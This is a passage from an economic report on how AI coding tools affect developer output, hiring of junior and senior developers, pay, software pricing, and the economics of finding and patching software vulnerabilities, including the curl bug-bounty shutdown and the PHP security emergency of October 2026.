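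The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. By then AI had written about 90 percent of them, according to the company's labels. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after first using an AI tool with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the old level. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so better models, AI reviewers or pressure from management could each have caused some of it. Two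 other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is conclusive.

Developers gained about 44 percent in codebases started since 2022 and about 12 percent in older ones, though the second estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. This may help explain the slowdown METR found in 2025, since the developers it studied worked on mature projects. Junior and senior developers gained similar amounts. Managers gained the most, 86 percent, probably because AI let people who had written little code start contributing again. That supports Garicano's prediction that once AI does most of a job's tasks, many more people can do the rest.

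Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If every reviewer had kept to the old workload, people would have reviewed about 43 percent of the changes, down from 89 percent. They reached 68 percent, mostly by approving more changes without comment. The share of pull requests with a comment from a person fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent, and the number without one roughly quadrupled.

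AI reviewers took over much of the rest. They examined about 19 percent of pull requests before the change and 84 percent after it. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors an AI author makes.

So far, developers at the company have not undone a larger share of changes than before, and they have been no more likely to submit a bug fix after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. But developers undo only the mistakes that somebody notices, and He and colleagues had no data on security incidents or on how hard the code is to maintain. The company they studied was also close to ideal for AI, so they regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

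Other evidence on quality is mixed. Faros AI found 9 percent more bugs in teams that used AI heavily, though those teams also produced more code. In Google's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but less stable software. The study of 6,000 sessions found more security vulnerabilities in code that agents wrote than in code that people wrote, but a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's work found no sign that quality had declined.

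All of these data end by about spring 2026, and models have improved since, so the data are weak evidence of how much faster a developer is today.

### Who employers are hiring

US employers had about 1.69 million software developers in 2025, according to the official count in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). Developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, as the computer scientist Daniel Lemire shows in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026). The most recent monthly figures cover the computer systems design industry, which employs many but not all developers. Employment in that industry peaked at 2.48 million in March 2023 and had fallen 5 percent, to 2.36 million, by September 2026, but was still above its pre-pandemic level. In Australia, developer employment has grown 25 percent since November 2022, according to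 Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026).

These totals combine age groups whose employment has moved in opposite directions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at about 25,000 US firms using payroll data from ADP. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these firms' employment of software developers has fallen sharply among those aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and risen among older developers. Press reports put the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20 percent, but they differ on whether it is measured from late 2022 or from 2024.

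Job advertisements for software roles have partly recovered. The job site Indeed counted almost 15 percent more US software postings by mid-2026 than in late February 2025, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Software postings were still about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

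Technology companies show a weaker trend. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. In November there were fewer openings than in March. Indeed covers all kinds of employers in the United States, so the growth in its data may come partly from companies outside the technology industry.

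Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have grown by 56 percent, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring in the core technology jobs has risen from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. This matches the worked example of the software feature, where deciding what to build becomes a larger part of the cost when code gets cheaper. But the difference in growth is modest and could have other causes.

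### How postings can rise while young developers lose ground

Job postings can rise while the number of employed young developers falls, because postings are for new hires and employment figures include everyone who already has a job. A company can advertise for more senior developers while hiring fewer graduates.

Age groups also shrink quickly when hiring slows, even if nobody loses a job. Suppose an industry hires 25,000 developers at age 22 each year and all of them stay. It then always has 100,000 developers aged 22 to 25, because 25,000 turn 26 each year as another 25,000 arrive. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, to 20,000 a year, the group shrinks to 80,000 within four years. The people who turned 26 still have their jobs but are counted in an older group.

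Raymond and Dillon found this pattern in 5,425 large firms that used GitHub's business service. Growing firms tend to buy new tools, so a simple comparison makes AI look good for jobs. In their data, adopters had 1.8 percent more software engineers. To get around this, they used the dates on which firms had to review their GitHub contracts. Firms with earlier reviews got an earlier sales pitch for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and the review dates were already fixed when GitHub launched it for companies in January 2023.

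A contract review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points after a year and lowered technical hiring by about 8 percent. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, hiring fell by about 36 percent at the firms that bought Copilot because of the review. For junior software engineers, the estimated fall was about 45 percent. The number of people leaving did not detectably change, and neither did total technical employment after 12 months.

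The estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of 3 to 65 percent for technical hiring and 1 to 85 percent for junior engineers. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot was a much weaker tool than today's agents, and Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. But hiring of accountants and financial analysts at the same firms did not change after the reviews, which makes it less likely that the contract dates merely coincided with a general slowdown.

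Chen and Stratton, by contrast, could not attribute any significant change in employment to AI at the 700 firms they studied. The two results may be compatible, because a fall in hiring takes time to reduce the number of people employed. A firm that replaces 20 percent of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a third shrinks by less than 7 percent in the first year, which is easy to miss among normal changes in staff numbers.

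### Interest rates, overhiring, taxes and offshoring

AI cannot have caused the initial fall in demand for developers. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) uses Indeed's daily index, in which US software job postings peaked on February 28, 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. By the time ChatGPT came out, postings had fallen 39 percent, more than half of their total decline.

The US Federal Reserve began raising its main interest rate two weeks after the peak, taking it from near zero to more than 5 percent in about a year and a half. Companies pay for software development before it earns them money, so higher rates make it less attractive. A project that costs $100 today and returns $120 in five years is worth doing at zero interest. At 5 percent, that $120 is worth $94 today, so the project loses money.

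Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, when software job postings reached 2.3 times their earlier level. Some of the later fall reversed this. Cuts in hiring usually affect young people most, because they are looking for a first job.

US tax law changed at the same time. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years, so a young company that spent all its revenue on programmers could owe tax on a profit it never made. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of how much the tax changes affected hiring. Restoring the deduction may have contributed to the recent recovery in job postings, in which case demand created by cheaper code explains less of that recovery.

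Offshoring is harder to judge, because a job that moved abroad looks the same in US payroll data as one that disappeared. In Rachitsky's two sources, engineering openings rose 44 percent between January 2024 and late 2026, while hiring fell 17 percent. Rachitsky takes this as a sign that good engineers are hard to find, but the openings are worldwide and the hires are only in the United States, so companies may have filled some of those openings elsewhere. Companies also post jobs they never fill, which the recruiting software firm Greenhouse estimated made up 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform.

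The evidence that AI reduced employment among young developers is stronger from 2024 on. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that once the payroll study controls for a broad set of other causes, young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs does not decline notably until 2024. Models had improved greatly by then. Raymond and Dillon's comparison is also hard to explain by interest rates or tax, since firms with early and late contract reviews faced the same rates and broadly the same tax rules in the same months.

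Other researchers attribute much of the shift away from young workers to remote work, which makes it harder to train them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which exposure to remote work explains the falling share of junior hires in AI-exposed jobs. The Lab's own study found that the decline among young workers remained after controlling for remote work. Their effects are hard to separate because many jobs are easy to do both remotely and with AI.

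The most likely explanation is that higher interest rates and earlier overhiring caused most of the collapse in 2022 and 2023, and that AI has since kept junior hiring low while employers compete for experienced developers. The evidence for the first claim is the timing, which is clear, but the second is based largely on one natural experiment with wide margins of error and on payroll trends that may have other causes.

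### What developers earn

Average pay for US software developers is about $148,000 a year, which Lemire says is slightly higher than in 2021. An average can rise even when nobody gets a raise. For example, if a company has 20 junior developers earning $100,000 and 80 senior ones earning $160,000, the average is $148,000. If it loses four juniors and does not replace them, the average rises to $150,000.

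The increase is therefore weak evidence that companies pay more for judgment. A direct test would compare pay over time for the same kind of developer at firms that adopted AI earlier and later, but Raymond and Dillon list wages among the questions they have yet to answer. The change in hiring is already clear enough to matter for graduates who don't get developer jobs and so aren't counted in average pay.

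Payments to AI suppliers are growing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is equivalent to about $10,000 a year, or 7 percent of the average US developer's pay. It works out to roughly $19 per pull request, not counting the time people spend on review.

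## Software prices and who keeps the saving

AI has made code much cheaper to write, but official price indexes show little sign that software prices have fallen. Businesses pay about as much for packaged software as they did before ChatGPT, or slightly more. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply, yet companies' AI spending per developer has risen. Freelancers who do the kind of work chatbots do have lost some income.

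### What a model charges

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Because models keep improving, a fair comparison tracks the price of the same ability over time. In 2025, Epoch AI took scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks and measured how fast the price of matching them fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 each year. Depending on the score, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

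Another article from Epoch AI estimates the fall at 5 to 10 times a year and explains why even that may be too high. Companies make cheap models partly by distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output. Distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less reliable elsewhere, and models below a certain size may not work well as agents.

### What a finished task costs

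The tokens are only part of what a finished piece of code costs. Some attempts fail, and somebody has to find out which. If a person reads every attempt, then:

cost per finished task = (AI cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an agent uses $2 of tokens per attempt, a developer spends $10 of working time reading the result, and half the attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $24. If tokens become 90 percent cheaper, the task still costs $20.40. A better model that succeeds 80 percent of the time at the old token price lowers the cost to $15. With the original model and token price, automatic tests that reject every failed attempt would lower it to $14, because the developer would read only one attempt per task. Companies therefore have good reason to keep buying the newest models even when last year's are almost free.

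The median user's monthly AI coding cost at a typical company rose from about $5 to $81 in ten months, according to Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking such costs. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 23 percent of technology leaders reported spending $200 to $500 per developer a month on tokens for coding agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Gartner*. About 6 percent spent more than $2,000, according to Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer*.

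AI spending varies even more across the whole economy. The investor Tunguz quotes June 2026 figures from the Ramp AI Index, in which the median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month and the top 1 percent spent $7,449.

Gartner (2026) predicts that AI coding costs will overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. Average US pay is about $148,000 a year, or $12,300 a month, so a company that now spends $500 a month per developer would have to spend about 25 times as much to reach that level. Companies can also cut back when they notice how much they are spending. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike describes a startup that found it was spending $10,000 a week, enough to hire a good engineer, and sharply reduced its spending within a couple of days.

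Spending per developer can rise because each task costs more or because developers do more tasks, so it doesn't show the cost of a finished task. The $19 per pull request at the company He and colleagues studied is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but it leaves out the value of the changes.

How suppliers bill also affects who pays for failures. Under a flat monthly fee, the supplier bears the cost when an agent tries five times to fix a bug. GitHub moved every Copilot plan to billing by use on June 1, 2026, and Cursor, another coding tool, had moved to credits in 2025, so customers now pay for more of the failed attempts.

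### What freelancers charge

Freelance markets should show price changes early, because clients and freelancers agree on a new price for each job, but most of the research measures the number of jobs. After ChatGPT's release, job posts for software and web development on one large platform fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual work, and posts for writing fell by 30 percent, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

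The same review describes a study in which freelancers in exposed writing-related occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. That works out to a fall of about 3 percent in average pay per job, though this may be because the better-paid jobs disappeared first. In another study, which ran to October 2023, web developers completed more jobs and earned more after ChatGPT arrived. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers in exposed occupations fared no better than the rest and may have fared worse.

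These early studies mostly cover chatbots that could draft a page or a function but not build a whole website. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, has more recent data. Web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 2.0 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest loss of any category. Quality-assurance testing gained 0.6 points, which is consistent with checking becoming a larger part of the work. But mobile development gained 2.3 points, even though an app is about as easy to check as a website.

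Chin and colleagues also compared posts that involve AI with other posts in the same line of work and the same month. The AI-related posts offered fixed budgets about 52 percent higher, but hourly rates only about 1.5 percent higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days on the AI-related jobs. Together, the higher rate and extra hours make a bill about 43 percent larger, so most of the difference in budgets probably comes from bigger projects. Because the comparison is between two kinds of work at the same time, it doesn't show whether freelancers charge less than they did in 2022.

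Even a series of hourly rates since 2022 could fail to show a large fall in prices. If a website that took 20 hours at $50 an hour now takes 8, the client pays $400 instead of $1,000 at the same hourly rate. With a fixed price, the freelancer could keep the $1,000 and the spare hours, at least until others with the same tools offer a lower price. That is likely to happen quickly on global platforms, where far more people look for work than find it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, uses the term "adoption bind" in describing people who depend on tools that their clients could use instead of hiring them.

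### What businesses and households pay for software

According to the US government's *Producer Price Index by Commodity*, available in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, the price index for business application software averaged 117.0 in 2022 and 118.0 in 2025, with December 2008 set at 100. US consumer prices rose by about 10 percent over those three years, so software became cheaper relative to other things, but it had already been doing so for more than a decade before ChatGPT.

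Annual averages are safer than single months because the series varies sharply from month to month. It fell 7 percent between April and May 2025 and rose 9.5 percent between December 2025 and January 2026. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, which covers software publishers as a whole, has barely changed in two decades.

| Official US price series | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Business application software | 2022 average to 2025 average | +0.8% |
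| Business application software | January–May 2025 to January–May 2026 | +4.5% |
| Software publishers as a whole | December 2003 to May 2026 | +5.4% |
| Consumer software and accessories | November 2025 to March 2026 | about +20% |
| Consumer software and accessories | June 2025 to June 2026 | +17% |
| Consumer software and accessories | October 2026 alone | −1.5% |

Consumer prices have moved more sharply. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report in *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a US Federal Reserve note, that the consumer index fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years, or about three-quarters in total. Then, between November 2025 and March 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent. Hoenig (2026) reports in *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* that in June it was up a record 17 percent on the year. According to the Bureau of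 Labor Statistics, it has since fallen in some months, including October, though October's 1.5 percent drop is within the margin of error.

Much of the jump may have little to do with software. The index includes flash drives, whose prices rose about 70 percent in those months as AI data centers bought up memory chips. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that flash drives and blank discs contributed 21 of the 73 points. The index also makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so when a spreadsheet program gains an AI assistant and costs more, the whole increase counts as inflation. To gauge the effect, the researchers measured how much AI models had improved on benchmarks over the same months. If consumer software improved a quarter as much, the annual rate excluding flash drives and discs would be 22 percent. If it improved half as much, the rate would be 1 percent. The estimate depends almost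 entirely on this fraction, which nobody knows.

AI features may also raise prices. Conventional software costs almost nothing to run for one more user, but an AI assistant uses computing power to answer each question. Barbarino and colleagues suggest that companies selling such tools for a flat subscription may raise the fee as customers use them more. A vendor could then save money on writing its program but spend the saving on running it.

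### Paying for results

Some vendors charge for each result instead of for each user or token. When Intercom, a customer-service software company, introduced its Fin agent in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem, and in 2025 added a price of 10 cents per action.

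Suppose 100 customers write to a company that pays $6 for a human agent to handle each request. An AI agent resolves half of the requests at 99 cents each, so the company pays $49.50 for work that would have cost $300. If each of the 100 attempts uses 20 cents of computing, the vendor spends $20 and keeps $29.50. The company saves $250.50, about 89 percent of the $280 total saving. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the vendor's profit rises to $47.50 and the company's bill stays the same. The company benefits from the cheaper computing only if a rival vendor offers a lower price.

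This kind of pricing suits only tasks whose outcomes both the buyer and the vendor can check. Customer service nearly qualifies. Under Intercom's rule, a conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer helped, or left without asking for more help. But a customer who left may have given up and phoned instead. If ten of the 50 "resolved" customers later phone, the company pays another $60 for human agents, and its saving falls from $250.50 to $190.50. The vendor's bill stays the same unless the contract cancels the charge for customers who make contact again within, say, a week.

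The vendor would object that the customer may have phoned about something else. Checking this means comparing the conversation with the company's phone records, which the vendor usually doesn't have. Payment by result also gives the vendor a reason to make human help hard to reach, much as a bonus for each feature gives a programmer a reason to neglect bugs.

Software itself is harder to sell this way. A vendor could charge for each feature that passes agreed tests, but the buyer would pay before discovering any hidden security flaws. If the vendor charged for a rise in the buyer's sales, the two would argue over whether the software or the season caused it.

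### Why sellers can keep the saving

Writing code is only part of the cost of supplying software. Suppose a vendor with $100 of revenue spends $25 on development, including $15 on writing code. If AI cuts the cost of writing code by 90 percent, the vendor saves $13.50. Even if competition forced the vendor to pass on the whole saving, the price would fall by only 13.5 percent. The rest of the revenue covers deciding what to build, sales, support, hosting and profit.

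Competition is also weaker when switching vendors is expensive. Say a company pays $100,000 a year for accounting software, and a rival offers an equally good product for $70,000. Moving the records and retraining staff would cost $80,000. If the company plans three years ahead, switching is worthwhile only if the rival's product saves it more than $80,000 over that time, or about $26,700 a year. The existing vendor can therefore keep the customer by cutting its price to $96,600, a reduction of about 3 percent, even though the rival charges 30 percent less than the original price.

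AI could also lower the cost of switching. Much of the work of moving to a new system is converting records, which can be checked by confirming that the totals in the old and new accounts match. If switching cost $20,000, the existing vendor would have to cut its price to about $76,600. Vendors can resist by making data hard to export or by charging other companies for their software's access to it. Records built up over many years therefore become more valuable to a vendor as its program becomes easier to copy.

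A customer could also write its own replacement. The first version may now be cheap, but someone has to fix it, keep it secure and update it when tax rules change. If that takes half of one developer's time, it costs about $74,000 a year at average US pay. A customer that had been paying a vendor $100,000 a year would then save at most $26,000, and would take on the risk that its accounts are wrong. Part of what a customer pays a vendor for is to be responsible for those failures, which is one reason Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can accept liability to gain from AI. Simple tools that do little harm when they break are easier to replace, so their prices should fall first.

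The possibility that customers will write their own software can hold prices down even if none of them do. A vendor that knows its customer could build a substitute for $80,000 a year can't charge much more than that. The lower price would show up in price indexes, but a customer's switch to its own program would not, because the indexes follow the prices of products still on sale.

No one has published an estimate of how much of the saving on code has reached software buyers. An estimate would require the cost of developing particular products before and after vendors adopted AI, and what customers paid after discounts. How much sellers keep also matters for jobs, since employment is less likely to grow when they keep part of the saving. It may be too early to measure this, because business software contracts often run for a year or more. A vendor that halved its coding costs in spring 2026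 may not have to negotiate new prices with many of its customers until 2027.

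## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a fault in software that lets an outsider do something the owner hasn't allowed, such as read other customers' orders, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of one. AI has become good at finding vulnerabilities and showing that they work. Both tasks are checkable, because someone who tries to break into a system learns at once whether the attempt worked. Keeping a system secure still depends largely on judgment, because a hundred failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail.

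Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes this argument in the centre's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon also says defenders act on live systems. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a faulty security update can cut off a company's own staff. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive step and answer for it.

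Attackers also need only one flaw. Suppose a program has ten flaws and its owner's search has a 90 percent chance of finding each. The owner then has a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. An attacker whose search is just as good, but whose misses are unrelated to the owner's, has a 61 percent chance of finding a flaw the owner missed. If both use the same AI system and it always misses the same flaws, the attacker finds nothing new. Shared blind spots make AI a poor checker of AI work, but here they protect the owner, at least until the attacker gets a better system.

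### What it costs to find a flaw

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out under fixed rules. The value of a flaw in one can be measured by the money a thief could take. In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. The models broke into 207 of them and took about $550 million in simulated funds. The models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts, so the contracts attacked after that data ended are a better test. The models took $4.6 million in simulated funds from those.

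All 405 contracts had a known weakness, so these totals don't show whether searching for flaws is profitable. To test that, the researchers had models examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The models found two flaws. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulated money and used about $3,476 of computing, or $1.22 per contract, for an average profit of $109 per flaw.

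A profit of 6 percent is too small to attract many thieves, but it depends heavily on the price of AI. If computing costs halved, the profit would rise about ninefold, to $1,956. Competition would reduce the profit. If two thieves searched the same contracts and each had an even chance of reaching the money first, each would spend $3,476 and expect to steal $1,847.

The calculation looks similar for contract owners. The average contract in the sample had about $1.30 of expected theft and cost $1.22 to search, so an owner would just break even by searching it first. But an owner can search before launch without racing anyone, and preventing a theft also avoids losing customers.

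Models have improved a great deal since then. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two of them have solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contains no planted flaws. Software makers are also fixing far more flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month and that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). He credits AI with speeding this up. The counts don't include the cost per flaw, and many of the flaws may be minor.

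### Prices for exploits and for reports

Some companies buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Its top offer in 2019 was $3 million. Software makers compete for the same discoveries with bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report a flaw privately. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million.

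These prices rose while AI was getting better at programming, but they apply to the rarest attacks, on phones whose makers spend heavily on protection. A broker's list also gives only its offers, and the sums it actually pays are private. Both lists are older than the strongest models, so they don't show how prices have changed in 2026.

For ordinary flaws, the cost of writing a report has fallen much more clearly than the cost of checking one. Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw. If a careful report takes $400 worth of work, sending it makes sense only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of being right. If AI writes a plausible report for $1, that threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Suppose also that one of the project's maintainers needs two hours, worth $150, to check each report. If half the reports are right, the project spends $300 on checking for every real flaw, but if only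 one in twenty is right, it spends $3,000, six times the bounty.

The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices, stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in February 2026 that such reports made up 30 to 70 percent of submissions, a problem that hadn't existed two years earlier. Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, proving that a report is nonsense takes the maintainers a lot of extra time.

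AI also helps curl. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg says the project has fixed problems in response to over 100 useful reports whose senders had used AI. But even a strong model's findings need checking. When curl's team reviewed five vulnerabilities reported in a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, they confirmed one, found that three were false alarms, and classed the other as an ordinary bug.

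Ending the payments removes the reward for good reports as well as bad ones. A project could instead ask for a $50 deposit and return it whenever the flaw is real. In the example above, a report that costs $1 to produce would then be worth sending only if it had at least about a 9 percent chance of being right, up from 0.2 percent. A deposit would also discourage honest students and volunteers, and someone would have to handle the money.

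The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use, instead ask reporters to do part of the checking. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), team member Alexandre Daubois writes that reporters may use AI but must first reproduce the problem on a real copy of PHP. Ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw. Between July 1 and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports, about seven for each one published. Some of the closed reports were duplicates of real flaws, so the share of worthless reports is lower than this ratio suggests.

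The team uses AI to group related reports and test whether an attack works, but a person makes every decision. Gan's formula for the checked share fits the team's position, since a small team can keep up with a growing number of reports only if machines settle more of them. Most companies that depend on PHP pay nothing toward this work. The PHP Foundation, which employs some of the maintainers, is asking them for money, so it has an interest in stressing how stretched the team is. But one would expect the backlog it describes when reports take almost no effort to send.

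### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs of a serious fault. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team made decisions by consensus, feared choosing wrongly, and let the work stall for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure.

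On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP. Twelve days later it reported a working attack that exploited a fault in the software. OpenAI independently reported the same fault that day, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too. The maintainers then made the repair their top priority, with several people eventually working around the clock, and released it on October 21, 71 days after the reports. News had leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release.

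Website operators then had to install the patch. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patch's release. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that large-scale attacks began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

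The emergency did less damage than many people feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that operators largely averted a wave of mass hacks. But in November PHP's maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October patch had only partly fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

A simple model shows why installing updates matters so much. Suppose a million websites have a flaw, and each day half of the remaining vulnerable sites install the update. An attacker who needs a week to study the update and build an exploit finds about 8,000 sites still vulnerable. An attacker who needs 90 minutes finds nearly all of them. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that in July 2026, attacks on a flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, began about 90 minutes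 after the update came out.

Repairs can be quick when one company controls the product. cPanel, which makes server software, reports in *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) that it released an update about 28 hours after a confirmed report, and that over 98 percent of its servers now run an updated version. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many servers attackers reached first. PHP's maintainers had a harder job because they had to protect many programs they didn't write.

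### Faster attacks with old methods

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), describes attackers who combine automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and the NCSC believes good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

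An old weakness may have survived because attacking it wasn't worth anyone's time. If a break-in at a small company earns a criminal $200 on average and one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt is worth $20. That is too little to justify an hour of a person's work, but an automated tool that costs $2 per attempt makes an average profit of $18, even though its methods are no better. Cheaper attacks therefore reach smaller companies, which had relied on being unattractive targets and often have no security staff.

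Attacks rose later than many officials expected. In September software makers were issuing patches at record rates with no comparable increase in attacks, and experts still hadn't seen one in early November. Criminals may have needed time to adopt the tools. Part of the increase may also reflect better detection, because the new attacks are easy to notice.

### Security jobs, spending and insurance

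US employers posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs between January and September 2026, 26.4 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) by the recruitment company CyberSN. The report counts job advertisements, with duplicates removed. Postings were unusually high in 2025, up 31 percent from 2024, and the 2026 figure is only 4 percent below that of 2024. Press reports of a four-year low, such as Zorz's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026), are accurate, but the comparison begins in 2023.

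The mix of jobs has changed more steadily than the total. CyberSN gives each job type's share of postings, so the number of postings for each type can be estimated.

| Type of work | Postings, January–September 2023 | Postings, January–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 25,700 | 34,900 | +36% |
| Defending systems | 128,800 | 97,900 | −24% |
| Securing a company's own products | 39,100 | 30,200 | −23% |
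| Testing systems by attacking them | 12,600 | 10,800 | −14% |
| All cybersecurity postings | 273,498 | 235,786 | −14% |

Compliance staff decide which risks a company may take and show regulators that it follows the rules. This work relies more on judgment than most of the other categories do, so its growth fits the idea that demand moves toward judgment, though new regulation could also explain it. Postings for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how, fell 27 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Their work is the most checkable in the field, but the drop covers only one quarter, and attack testing as a whole has kept the same share of postings since 2023.

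Experienced workers are doing better than junior ones, as in software development. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), senior cybersecurity roles across the G7 countries grew 65 percent in a year, while junior roles grew 5.9 percent. That growth is hard to reconcile with CyberSN's falling US total. The two counts cover different countries and probably different periods, so neither shows how many security workers employers want, and neither measures pay.

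In July 2025 Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on security would grow from $213 billion in 2025 to $240 billion in 2026. If the forecast was about right, companies are spending more on security while advertising fewer US jobs, which would mean that more of the money goes to software and outside services. In the G7 report, 36 percent of leaders named AI-powered defense as their top investment priority for the next two years.

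Insurance against cyberattacks had been getting cheaper. By the index of the insurance broker Marsh, US prices more than doubled in the year to late 2021, after a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Prices later turned down, and in 2025 they were falling by 6 or 7 percent a year worldwide. Those figures come from before the rise in AI-assisted attacks. (Policies that cover mistakes by a company's own AI agents are a separate product.)

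If attacks become more common, premiums should rise most for companies that update slowly. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $1 million, and the insurer adds half of the expected loss for its costs and profit, making the premium $30,000. If the chance doubles, so does the premium, unless the company halves its risk by updating faster. Insurers can check how quickly a customer installs updates much more easily than whether the customer is secure. A flaw like PHP's is a greater worry for insurers, because it could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and premiums based on ordinary years wouldn't cover them.

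### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

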